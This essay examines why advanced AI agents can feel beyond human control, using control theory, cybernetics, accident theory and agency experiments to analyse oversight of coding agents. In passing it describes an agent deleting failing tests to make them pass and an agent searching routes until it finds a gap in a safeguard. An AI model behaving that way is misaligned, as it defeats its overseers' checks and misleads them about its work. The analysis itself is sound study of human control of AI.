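# Why advanced AI can feel beyond human control: opacity, speed and distribution, and how far the feeling matches the facts

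## Feeling in control and being in control

Loss of control is among the most discussed risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Academics and governments debate it, and several companies that build AI name it in their safety policies. The phrase usually refers to AI systems that people can no longer oversee or stop. It also describes a feeling, common among people who have never seen such a system fail, that nobody is directing where the technology goes. People can feel helpless over something they do control, and they can also be sure they control something when they don't.

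Suppose a software engineer writes instructions for ten AI agents one evening, starts them and goes to bed. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software gives the model the task, and the model writes a command. The software runs the command and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to write the next command. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or something interrupts it.

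Coding agents already work for many hours at a time. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) reports that single runs of Codex, the company's coding agent, regularly last more than six hours, often while the staff sleep. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, one agent works from a written specification for about 25 hours without interruption. At a talk that OpenAI wrote up in December 2025, an engineer showed a 12-hour run in which Codex started other agents, including a "watchdog" to make sure the work met its requirements. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, an article in a newsletter for software developers, reports that more and more engineers run several agents at once on separate tasks. Most of this evidence comes from a company promoting its own product, so it is good evidence that such runs occur, but not of how often they succeed.

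The engineer probably feels in control of which tasks the agents do, how the instructions are worded and whether to stop everything. But at three in the morning, they choose none of the commands the agents run. Whether this means they have lost control depends on what counts as control.

### What it takes to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of a person's goals, whereas most writing on AI treats it as something people have over the machine. A person is in control if they can set goals they could plausibly attain and then reliably attain them. Things that would happen anyway do not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Luck does not count either, because a lottery winner had no reliable way of winning. From here on, "actual control" means control in this sense, whether or not the person feels in control.

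Whether the sleeping engineer is in control depends on what control means. If it means control over the agents, the engineer loses it when an agent escapes supervision. If it means setting and reaching goals, the engineer can lack control even when all ten agents obey perfectly, because their instructions may contradict each other, and can keep it even when nobody watches the agents. Chin and colleagues illustrate the general point with a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry despite a good harvest.

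The definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so two people can agree on every fact about the night and still disagree about whether there was control. Finding working software on nine mornings out of ten may be ample control for a hobby website but far too little for hospital records. The definition is also broad enough to include a lorry with failed brakes, so "loss of control" no longer implies catastrophe. That breadth is useful for comparing the feeling of losing control with the facts, because people seldom feel they are losing only the ability to switch off a machine.

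Chin and colleagues list four requirements.

1. Someone must be able to set goals, and to set new ones when the old ones fail. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by changing the route or the flight, and loses it by insisting on the original road.
2. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening: finding out how things stand, choosing what to do, doing it, and looking again.
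3. The responses available must have enough variety to match the disturbances that arise. A heater that copes with frost may fail in a blizzard.
4. Where parts of the system pursue goals of their own, those sub-goals must serve the main one.

The engineer meets some of these conditions better than others. Setting goals was easy in the evening, but the engineer can't set new ones until morning. Each agent runs a fast feedback loop all night, while the engineer checks and responds only once, at breakfast. A stop button provides only one response, which doesn't help when a fault needs repair. Sub-goals need the most care, because an agent told to make every test pass may delete the tests that fail, and two agents may each do sound work that undoes the other's. Chin and colleagues count such agents both as part of the system that a person uses and as "entities" that set goals themselves. They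 mean this in a functional sense, as when people say a company wants profit, and don't claim that the agents are conscious.

In their account, control is also relative to who has it and at what level. A delivery company does not decide how its driver takes a corner, but it controls what it cares about if the parcels arrive on time. If the driver steals the lorry, control passes from the company to the driver. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without commanding each sheep. Similarly, the engineer may not control any single line of the new program and still control whether there is a program by Friday. Giving up control of the details can even help keep control of the result, since managers who dictate every step to skilled staff tend to get worse solutions. The fact that people no longer perform or check each step therefore does little to show whether they are in control.

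In the case of AI, three levels need separating:

- A user has more or less control over a tool. The engineer wants working software and either gets it or does not.
- A developer has more or less control over a model. The company that trained the model inside the agents can retrain it, restrict it or withdraw it, but it has to get acceptable behaviour across an immense number of tasks it will never see.
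- A society has more or less control over the course of the technology: which systems companies build, how fast, and for what uses.

Having control over AI at one level does not ensure control at the next. An engineer may get exactly the software they asked for from an AI coding agent but have no say in whether such agents will replace junior colleagues. Every company may steer its own models competently while competition between companies leads to a pace of development that none of them would have chosen.

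Some theorists doubt that the third level makes sense. Watson and Brezovec, social-systems theorists whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that nobody can command a political system or a public debate from outside; one can only disturb it and see how it reacts. Chin and colleagues answer that watching a system, shaping its conditions and adjusting is much of what they mean by control. That answer works well for a government with a policy but less well for humanity, where the first requirement is already in doubt. No body sets humanity's goals for AI, and without a goal it is hard to say what would count as reaching it reliably. A person who says "we have lost control of AI" may therefore be describing humanity's failure to ever form a group that could control it.

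### What it is to feel in control

In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) analysed more than 100 of psychologists' terms for control and sorted them using a distinction between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Objective control is how much control the situation and the person's abilities allow. Subjective control is how much control the person believes they have. Experiences of control are what the person goes through while acting and seeing the results.

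The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides these beliefs into contingency, which is whether anyone could control the outcome, and competence, which is whether the person is able to do so themselves. Someone can hold one belief without the other. The engineer may be certain that good instructions produce good software but doubt their own ability to write them. Someone else may trust their own skill completely but think that nothing a single person does will affect how AI develops. Both would report a lack of control, but they would need different remedies.

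"Felt control" here means how far a person experiences or judges themselves to be steering what happens, so it covers what Skinner treats separately as beliefs and experiences of control. The two differ, and laboratory researchers likewise separate an immediate feeling of agency from a considered judgement of it. During the overnight run, the engineer is asleep for eight hours and has no experience of controlling the agents, so any felt control that remains is only belief.

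Crossing felt with actual control gives four cases.

| | Has control | Lacks control |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels in control** | A driver on a familiar dry road | A pedestrian pressing the button at a crossing whose lights run on a fixed timer |
| **Does not feel in control** | A nervous learner whose car nonetheless goes and stops where the learner intends | An airline passenger in heavy turbulence |

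Mismatches between feeling in control and being in control are not rare. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, an experiment published in 2025, exposed people to unpleasant stimulation and gave one group no means of controlling it. It then grouped participants by how their sense of control developed during the task. Of those with no control, 52.5% had a low sense of it. The other 47.5% perceived some control that they did not have, and they showed weaker emotional stress reactions. In the group that did have a means of control, only eight people felt little of it, and they also did worse at the task. Their feeling was fairly accurate, because they could not make use of the control they had been given. People with a stop button can be in the same position. The experiment shows how readily people can feel in control when they are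 not, but its percentages can't be applied to AI users because it tested a brief laboratory stressor that participants faced alone.

A small case from work with coding agents shows the opposite mismatch, being in control without feeling it. In February 2026 the software engineer Simon Willison wrote that he had lost a whole feature among several parallel agents and had no idea which copy of the project held it. The code had been in a temporary folder and vanished when the computer crashed. The agent's session logs still contained everything, and the agent could rebuild the feature from them. Willison could have recovered the feature all along but did not know it. Control that depends on a forgotten log is arguably close to luck, so the case sits near the border between the two cells.

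*Sense of control buffers against stress* (2026) notes that, in stress research, objective control has long seemed to matter only as far as people perceive it. Feeling calm does not fix broken code, but feelings affect what people do next and so can change the actual situation. Chin and colleagues give the example of a driver whose rear wheels begin to slide on a bend and who makes the skid worse by braking to regain full control. They see the opposite danger in AI tools, which can give people a false sense of productivity and lead them to set goals they cannot reach.

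### Opacity, speed and distribution

People often cite opacity, speed and distribution when they explain why AI seems beyond their control. None of these properties by itself means that people have lost control. Passengers fly safely on planes whose engines they do not understand, and an airbag is useful because it reacts faster than the driver can.

Opacity is the difficulty of knowing what a system is doing or why. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a company hides how its system works from competitors or from people who would game it. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third arises because machine learning operates at a scale and in a form that human reasoning cannot follow. Disclosure rules can remedy secrecy, and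 training or expert advice can make up for a lack of knowledge, but neither does much about the third kind, which affects even experts with full access.

That third kind comes from how neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, are made. A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this simple arithmetic through many layers to produce an output. Programmers don't choose the weights. Training starts with random ones, compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A large model has billions of weights. Its makers can look up any of them, but a weight's value doesn't show its purpose, and what the network has learned lies in how vast numbers of weights act together. In an older kind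 of AI, which follows rules that people wrote, an expert could trace an answer back to the rule behind it.

Our engineer may meet all three kinds of opacity in a single morning. The model's weights are a trade secret, some of the new code is in a programming language the engineer never learned, and nobody can say exactly why one agent chose the design it did.

Speed here means how fast a system acts or changes compared with the time people need to notice, decide and respond. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs fell into a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. Chin and colleagues point out that these were standard algorithms with no AI in them. Speed in this sense depends on the people as well as the system. An engineer who is watching closely can keep up with an agent that issues a command every few seconds, but not if the engineer falls asleep. The same comparison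 applies over longer periods, since laws take years to pass and models change within months.

Distribution is the spreading of actions or decisions over many machines, people or organisations, so that no single one controls the whole. Chin and colleagues cite two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a book cost more than $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who documented the case in 2011, found that one program kept its price a fraction below the rival's while the other kept its price about 27% above, so each round of adjustment raised both. Little about this was opaque, since each rule fits in a sentence, and the prices changed slowly enough for Eisen to follow them day by day. Each program did exactly what its owner had set it to do, but together they produced a price that nobody intended and that made the book impossible to sell.

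## Formal arguments: how opacity, speed and distribution can remove control

Opacity, speed and distribution can each remove control, but only past a certain point. Two fields offer ways to find that point. Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system near a desired state, and cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Some of their results are theorems, which experiments cannot overturn, but people can dispute whether the assumptions fit a particular case, and they often do so with AI.

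### Too few responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in 1956. In Ashby's terms, a regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes acceptable, and a disturbance is anything that could make them unacceptable. The regulator picks a response to each disturbance, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome.

The law can be stated as a count. Suppose there are D kinds of disturbance and R possible responses, and that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. Then at least D/R distinct outcomes will occur once every disturbance has occurred. This is because each outcome can follow from at most one disturbance per response, and so from at most R disturbances in total. For example, with four disturbances and two responses, there will be at least two distinct outcomes.

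| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Disturbance 1** | outcome A | outcome B |
| **Disturbance 2** | outcome B | outcome A |
| **Disturbance 3** | outcome C | outcome D |
| **Disturbance 4** | outcome D | outcome C |

An overseer who wants outcome A can get it from the first by approving and from the second by refusing, but cannot get it from the third or fourth. At least two outcomes therefore remain possible.

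Suppose the engineer with ten coding agents stays up all night and makes them ask permission for every command. If there are 1,000 kinds of disturbance and the engineer can only approve or refuse, at least 500 distinct outcomes remain, however wisely the engineer chooses. If only 50 of the possible outcomes are acceptable, each can follow from at most two disturbances, one for each response, so at least 900 of the 1,000 disturbances lead to unacceptable outcomes. To handle all 1,000, the engineer would need at least 20 possible responses, such as editing the command or restoring an earlier version of the program. Twenty might not be enough, since the law gives only a minimum.

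An overseer may also not use all the responses it has. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) from its effective variety (what it will do in operation), and they apply Ashby's law to effective variety. An overseer who has 20 options but approves everything out of habit is using only one response, so all 1,000 outcomes get through.

The argument's weak point is its assumption, since refusing a command often means that nothing happens, whatever the command was. If every refusal led to the same harmless standstill, the engineer could reduce 1,000 disturbances to one outcome by refusing everything. But the engineer wants working software, and refusals lead to different outcomes wherever something needed doing. Refusing a faulty repair to a leaking database leaves the database leaking, and refusing a faulty payment leaves a bill unpaid. A person with only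 a veto may therefore be well placed to prevent harm but not to get results.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry on cybernetics, raises a related objection. Variety can fall without any matching response, through what engineers call buffering. A bacterium has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, yet it usually finds food and escapes poison in a complicated environment. Ashby's mathematics can account for this. If the surroundings give up to 100 disturbances the same outcome under each response, the minimum number of outcomes falls from 500 to five. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, works the same way. An agent may have 100 different ways to wreck the files inside it, but in every case the engineer throws the sandbox away.

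### What a regulator has to know

Having many responses helps little if the engineer cannot tell when to use each one. This is perhaps the plainest formal link between opacity and a loss of control. Suppose the engineer has 50 responses but sees only a warning light with four colours. Every disturbance that turns the light amber gets the same response, and likewise for the other colours, so the engineer uses at most four of the 50. Under Ashby's assumption, at least 250 outcomes remain.

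In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) study a regulator that responds to events in a system. The events occur with fixed frequencies, and each combination of event and response gives one outcome. The best regulator makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes spread more evenly. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same event. They call such a regulator a model of the system because each event determines one response, as each place corresponds to one point on a map.

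The proof works by contradiction. If the best regulator sometimes met the same event with different responses that gave different outcomes, it could use the response with the more common outcome more often. With only two outcomes, this might shift their shares from 60 and 40 per cent to 70 and 30, lowering the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. But the best regulator cannot be improved, so all the responses it uses for one event must give the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them without changing the outcome.

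This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed them as "unnecessarily complex". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post, objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that a device that merely copies its input to its output would count as a model. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, observes that the theorem has been proved only in limited settings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

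*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement that needs fewer assumptions. Whenever a regulator can keep things within acceptable bounds, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the regulator. None of this shows that people must understand the billions of weights in a neural network before they can control what it does.

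*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes some circumstances in which a regulator does need a model in the everyday sense. Information arrives in stages, storing it takes resources, and later information can present many different problems, so the regulator cannot know at the start which facts will matter. To make the best possible decisions while storing as little as possible, it must keep exactly its current probabilities for the state of the system. Real people never decide perfectly, so the result applies to them only loosely. It still fits the engineer at breakfast better than it fits a thermostat, because the engineer reads the night's logs without knowing which fault will turn up at noon and needs a working picture of the whole program to be ready for it.

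Conant and Ashby also distinguish two ways of regulating, using a cow's body temperature as an example. In the first, part of the cow's brain increases heat production only after the blood has cooled. In the second, nerves in the skin can detect cold air and start the heating before the blood cools. The first way can never remove all variation, because the error is its only source of information. An overseer who cannot see into an AI system, and learns of its faults only when something breaks, has to correct it in the first way and is always somewhat late.

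### Acting too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, saw understanding a machine too late as one of the main dangers of automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what its makers put in and so always stays open to their correction. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener argued that people might well understand such a machine eventually, but that this could be long after it had finished its task.

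Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, an illness in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because they no longer sense their body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch but lack the information needed to use it. When a machine handles data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He proposed that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance.

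Control theory can put a figure on "too late". The simplest equation for a growing problem and a delayed correction is

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

Here x(t) is the deviation at time t, meaning how far the process is from where it should be, and dx/dt is how fast that deviation is changing. The rate at which the deviation grows if nobody intervenes is a, the strength of the correction is k, and the delay before a correction takes effect is τ (tau). The correction at any moment is proportional to the deviation a time τ earlier.

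Without a delay, the equation reduces to dx/dt = (a − k)·x, and any k larger than a makes the deviation shrink. A delay changes this because the correction responds to an outdated deviation. It keeps pushing after the process has reached its target, so the process overshoots, and the next correction pushes it back too hard. People do much the same when they keep turning a shower tap before the warmer water has reached them.

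Between swings that die out and swings that grow lies a borderline case, in which the deviation swings for ever at a constant size. Putting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions, a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Write θ for the angle ωτ. Dividing the second condition by the first gives ω = a·tan θ, and since τ = θ/ω, the longest delay that a correction of strength k can tolerate is

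τ_max = (1/a) · (θ / tan θ), where cos θ = a/k

For any angle between zero and a right angle, θ (in radians) is smaller than tan θ, so the longest delay is always below 1/a. As k falls towards a, θ shrinks towards zero and the longest delay rises towards 1/a. If k is a or less, the correction cannot outweigh the growth. So some strength of correction can stabilise the process if and only if aτ < 1. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) gives the same limit as an example of how delay can stop feedback of any strength from working. Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, notes that linear equations with delays have no general test of stability, and concentrates on a simple family that includes this one.

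A process that doubles every 10 minutes has a growth rate a of ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069 per minute, so 1/a is about 14.4 minutes. Someone who makes corrections in proportion to what they last saw can control the process only if the delay between observation and correction is shorter than 14.4 minutes. Stronger corrections require an even shorter delay.

| Strength of correction | Longest tolerable delay |
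|---|---|
| 1.1 times the growth rate | 13.5 minutes |
| 2 times the growth rate | 8.7 minutes |
| 5 times the growth rate | 4.0 minutes |

An uncorrected deviation grows about 2.7-fold in time 1/a, so the correction in effect has to arrive before the deviation has grown that much. If the engineer's corrections always came eight hours late, they could stabilise only problems that took more than about five and a half hours to double. A legislature that always reacted three years late could stabilise only problems that took more than about two years to double.

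The limit applies only to problems that compound. If an agent puts the wrong colour on a web page at midnight, the page has the same wrong colour at breakfast, so a is zero and the delay only leaves the page wrong overnight. If an agent writes a faulty piece of code and the other nine copy it into their own work, a is greater than zero and the delay matters. No problem can grow forever, so the equation describes the early stages better than the later ones.

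A more serious objection is that the equation describes a controller who reacts to old information without estimating what has changed since. A controller who can predict the process can tolerate longer delays. If reports on the same process arrive 30 minutes late, a controller who knows that it doubles every 10 minutes can multiply the reported figure by eight, adjust for any corrections made in the meantime, and respond to the result. With a perfect prediction, the 14.4-minute limit no longer applies.

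But if the process really doubles every eight minutes, an uncorrected deviation has grown more than 13-fold since the report, and a correction sized for eightfold growth is much too small. The controller also cannot calculate the effects of a disturbance that began after the last report. Prediction makes up for slowness only as far as the controller knows how the process behaves. Opacity therefore makes the speed problem worse, because people who cannot predict what a system will do must wait and see.

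### Many parts and many hands

The two booksellers' pricing programs formed a single pair. The number of pairs among n agents is n(n − 1)/2, so ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. An overseer who spent one minute on each pair among 100 agents would need more than 82 hours, and would still miss any problem that takes three agents to produce, which could arise in any of 161,700 groups of three.

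Most of these possible interactions can be avoided. Dividing 100 agents into ten teams of ten, and letting teams communicate with each other only through one coordinator each, cuts the number of pairs that can communicate directly from 4,950 to 495. Companies and armies have long used the same method. The method works only if the agents have no other way of affecting each other. Agents in different teams can interfere with each other without exchanging messages if they edit the same file or spend from the same budget.

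The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on such hidden connections in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The book describes systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little slack, so there is no time to pause and no spare part or alternative route to fall back on.

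A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect each other in odd ways, but a timetabling error can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so it can fail fast, but usually in ways that engineers recognise. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal", meaning that they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

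Perrow also saw a dilemma for whoever runs such a system. Because the system is complex, nobody at the top can foresee every combination of faults, so people on the spot need to be free to improvise. But it is also tightly coupled, which leaves no time to improvise and requires central command and rehearsed responses. An organisation cannot easily have both, and adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

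Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this pessimism by studying organisations that seemed to manage both. On aircraft carriers, they found that crews followed strict rank in routine work but let whoever knew most take charge when things became dangerous. Other critics say there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so people are tempted to find both in any system that has just failed. Perrow's theory has no equivalent of aτ < 1, so it can identify a dangerous combination but not the point at which control is lost.

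People can also change how tightly a system is coupled without changing how capable its agents are. If the ten agents work on separate copies of the program, faults in different copies can't combine until the engineer merges the copies after breakfast. If the agents change the live website directly, faults can combine at three in the morning.

Spreading decisions over many people creates another difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980. People usually hold someone responsible for a harm if that person helped to cause it, could have known about it and could have acted otherwise. When many officials contribute to a government decision, it can be hard to find anyone who meets all three conditions. The same can happen if an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. The developer trained a model that behaves well in most tasks, a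 second company built the software that connects it to other programs, a manager approved its use, and an engineer wrote a slightly vague instruction. Each can truthfully say that their part would have done no harm without the others.

Rules can settle who is responsible for a system before anything goes wrong, but being responsible does not give anyone the means to control it. A ship's captain answers for the ship even when someone else was steering, and many legal systems make manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of carelessness. Thompson, too, thought that individuals could still bear responsibility in such cases. Control can still fail if the manager who has the authority to stop the agent does not know that anything is wrong, and the engineer who can see the fault has no permission to act. The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening then fails because its parts belong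 to different people.

### Control without understanding

People still control many things that they don't understand and that act faster than they do. A thermostat has two responses, on and off, and its owner may know nothing about electronics or the weather. It works because it meets the theorems' conditions. The owner accepts any temperature within a degree or two, so many physically different outcomes are acceptable. The walls buffer the room against the cold, and the switch reacts faster than the room cools. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that could read the temperature only once a year would fail however powerful the heating was.

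A circuit breaker responds to faults in one way, by cutting the current within a fraction of a second. Stock exchanges also have "circuit breakers", which are rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. A single response is enough when stopping is safe, because many different faults can then be handled the same way. This works in a kitchen, but a breaker alone is not enough for a hospital ventilator, because cutting the power could stop a patient's breathing.

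Limits set in advance avoid the speed problem because people decide on them before the process starts. In the evening, the engineer can cap what the agents may spend and block their access to customer records, and both limits hold all night without anyone watching. Such limits also reduce the kinds of disturbance an overseer must handle. If they rule out 900 of the 1,000 kinds, the minimum number of outcomes for an overseer who can only approve or refuse falls from 500 to 50.

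Institutions let people steer others whose work they could not do themselves. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that steers its drivers through constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target, so that they handle traffic in ways that serve the company. Democracies steer governments in a somewhat similar way, though Chin and colleagues add that if elections are too far apart, a society may be unable to correct its leaders in time.

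These arrangements also change what a person has to keep up with. The owner of a thermostat no longer has to correct the temperature, which can fall within an hour, and only has to notice when the thermostat goes wrong, which may not happen for years. Since the person only has to control the slow process while the device controls the fast one, there is good reason to think that people could stay in control of AI systems that act much faster than they do.

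*On Controllability of AI* (2020) brings both the law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem into the debate over whether people can control AI. Under their assumptions, the theorems establish conditions that any controller must meet, whether it controls a heater or an AI agent, but they don't show that AI's overseers fail to meet them. To show that, someone would have to measure how many kinds of fault an AI system produces, how many responses its overseers actually use, how quickly its faults spread and how well anyone can predict them. The results may differ between a coding agent in a sandbox and one connected to a bank.

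A simple safeguard with an excellent record against chance events, such as bad weather, can do much worse against an AI agent that searches for a way to reach its goal. Suppose the safeguard covers 999 out of 1,000 equally likely disturbances. If they arrive by chance, it fails about once in a thousand times. An agent that tries one route after another may reach the uncovered one on its first night, without any intention of escaping control, because the other routes were closed. Copies of the same agent may then find the same gap.

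Limits set in advance also have to be the right ones. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to produce as many bottles as possible. Its owner learns six months too late that production should have stopped, and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy.

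## Laboratory experiments on how control feels when a machine acts

The formal conditions for control concern what people are able to do, so someone can fail to meet them without feeling any loss of control. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory, for example, presumably felt in control for all six months. To find out what produces the feeling of control, psychologists sit people in front of simple machines, vary what the machines do, and measure the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing events through one's own actions.

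According to *From action intentions to action effects*, people notice their sense of agency mostly when it is disrupted, as when a light switch does nothing. In a review of the research, *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, Moore (2016) points out that the immediate feeling of agency can disagree with the considered judgement of it. Someone alone in a room who presses a key and gets an unexpected result may not feel that they caused it, but will probably conclude that they did because nobody else was there.

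### Where the feeling comes from

The oldest of the main theories, the comparator model, comes from research on movement. When a person reaches for a light switch, the brain turns the goal into a command for the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict the resulting sensations. If the actual sensations match the prediction, the person has a sense of agency. If they don't, that sense weakens. The body needs such predictions anyway because the senses are slow, and predicting lets a person correct a bad movement before it has gone far.

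The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed a rival theory that gives much less weight to the muscles. On this view, people feel they caused something if they thought of it just beforehand, it fit the thought, and they see no other plausible cause. The feeling is an inference and can be wrong. Moore, for example, describes taxi drivers who threw dice harder when they needed high numbers.

Moore and colleagues later combined the two theories. In their "cue integration" theory, the brain uses both its own predictions and outside evidence, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. In one experiment, pressing a key sometimes produced a tone. When the tone was very likely, an indirect measure showed signs of agency even when no tone followed. When the tone was unlikely, those signs appeared only if one followed.

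These theories give reasons to expect opacity, speed and distribution to weaken the sense of agency. An engineer who cannot tell what a coding agent will do next has no good prediction to compare with the result. If the agent acts before the engineer has thought of the action, the thought comes too late to seem like the cause. If the result arrives hours after the instruction, the two seem less connected. With ten agents at work, any result has at least ten plausible causes besides the engineer.

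Cue integration also suggests that people can tolerate a good deal of this, since they can use other evidence when one source fails. Moore notes that most people know nothing about what happens between pressing a key and seeing a letter on the screen, yet they feel in control of their typing. The expected letter appears at once, and nobody else is typing. A hidden mechanism therefore need not weaken the feeling of control if it behaves predictably. AI agents are a harder case because their behaviour is often difficult to predict too.

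### Measuring a feeling

Researchers can measure the sense of agency by asking people how far they caused something or felt in control of it. The answers mostly capture the judgement of agency, and people may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear. To study the immediate feeling, many researchers use an illusion of timing called intentional binding. When people act deliberately and the action has an effect, they tend to perceive the two as closer together in time than they were.

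*Beyond the "urge to move"* describes the original method. A participant watches a fast clock hand and reports where it was when they pressed a key, or when they heard a tone. They do this with the press alone, with the tone alone, and with a press that causes the tone. In the last case, people usually place the press later and the tone earlier. Suppose the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the press. If someone places the press 20 milliseconds too late and the tone 40 milliseconds too early, the reported gap is only 190 milliseconds. The shift does not occur when researchers trigger the movement with a magnetic pulse to the brain, which is the main reason for thinking the shift has to do with intention.

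A quicker method is to ask people how long the gap between the action and its outcome lasted. A shorter estimate means more binding, but it doesn't show whether the action seemed later, the outcome seemed earlier, or both. Most of the experiments with machines use this method.

### When people cannot see how the result came about

Some of the experiments described here hid the connection between people's actions and the results, though none used anything as opaque as a neural network. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 16 people each. Participants moved a pen across a tablet, aiming at a target on a screen. A cloak covered their arms and the cursor was invisible, so they saw only the target turn green for a hit or red for a miss. The computer sometimes gave false feedback, showing green after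 a near miss or red after a hit.

Under the comparator model, false feedback of either kind should lower the sense of agency, because it contradicts what the movement should have produced. Instead, participants felt in control when the target turned green and much less so when it turned red. Whether they had really hit the target made little or no difference. Schreiner and colleagues conclude that people compare the result with their goal and that the theory does not need to include predictions.

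That conclusion may go too far. Participants missed in roughly 70% of all trials, so their own predictions were probably a poor guide, and cue integration also implies that they would rely on the colour. Schreiner and colleagues reply that a theory becomes very hard to test if its defenders can always say that people were ignoring their own predictions. They accept that their experiments cannot rule out the simpler explanation that people like to take credit for success.

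They also describe earlier studies in which people steered a dot towards a target with arrow keys while a computer blocked every key press that would have sent it the wrong way. The help gave people less control over the dot's movements, but they reached the target more reliably and reported feeling more in control. Similarly, *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* finds that performance affects the feeling more than how closely the feedback follows the person's actions. The people steering the dot were mistaken if control means determining its movements, but not if it means reaching goals reliably, which is what Chin and colleagues count as control.

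The false green light is more worrying, because it made people feel in control of a hit that never happened. If the same holds for AI agents, opacity will barely reduce how much control people feel as long as the results look right, even when an agent wrongly reports success. Opacity should reduce that feeling mainly when people miss their goals or cannot tell whether they have met them.

### Sharing a task with a machine

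Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, divided a task between a person and a computer in four ways. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft blocked the way, the computer pointed it out. The person or the computer then had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel, and press a button to carry it out.

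| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest** | person | person | person |
| **Second** | computer | person | person |
| **Third** | computer | computer | person |
| **Full** | computer | computer | computer |

A message reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command. Participants estimated this delay each time, and after nine trials at each level of automation they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The real delays were the same at every level, but with each step up in automation the estimates grew longer, which suggests less binding, and the ratings fell.

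Under full automation, participants had no button to press and timed the delay from a light and a sound, so their longer estimates may come from the missing movement. The missing movement cannot explain the differences among the other three levels, where everyone pressed the same button. The effect was also absent at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding works within a window of time that depends on the task. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

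The third level is the most relevant to AI agents because it resembles approving an agent's commands one at a time. The aircraft turned only when the person pressed the button, so the person still decided whether it turned. But they felt less responsible for the turn than when they had chosen or entered the heading themselves. This weaker feeling is not obviously a mistake, because a person who only approves has fewer responses available, as the last section showed.

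*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online studies of how control feels when a person gives an instruction and the computer carries out the final step. The first study recruited 36 people. Participants pressed a key, which caused a beep, then a synthetic voice said a direction, and then a square moved that way. They pressed either an arrow key, which the voice obeyed, or the space bar, which let the voice pick a direction at random. Binding, in which people underestimate the time between an action and its result, appeared only between the key press and the beep. People overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction.

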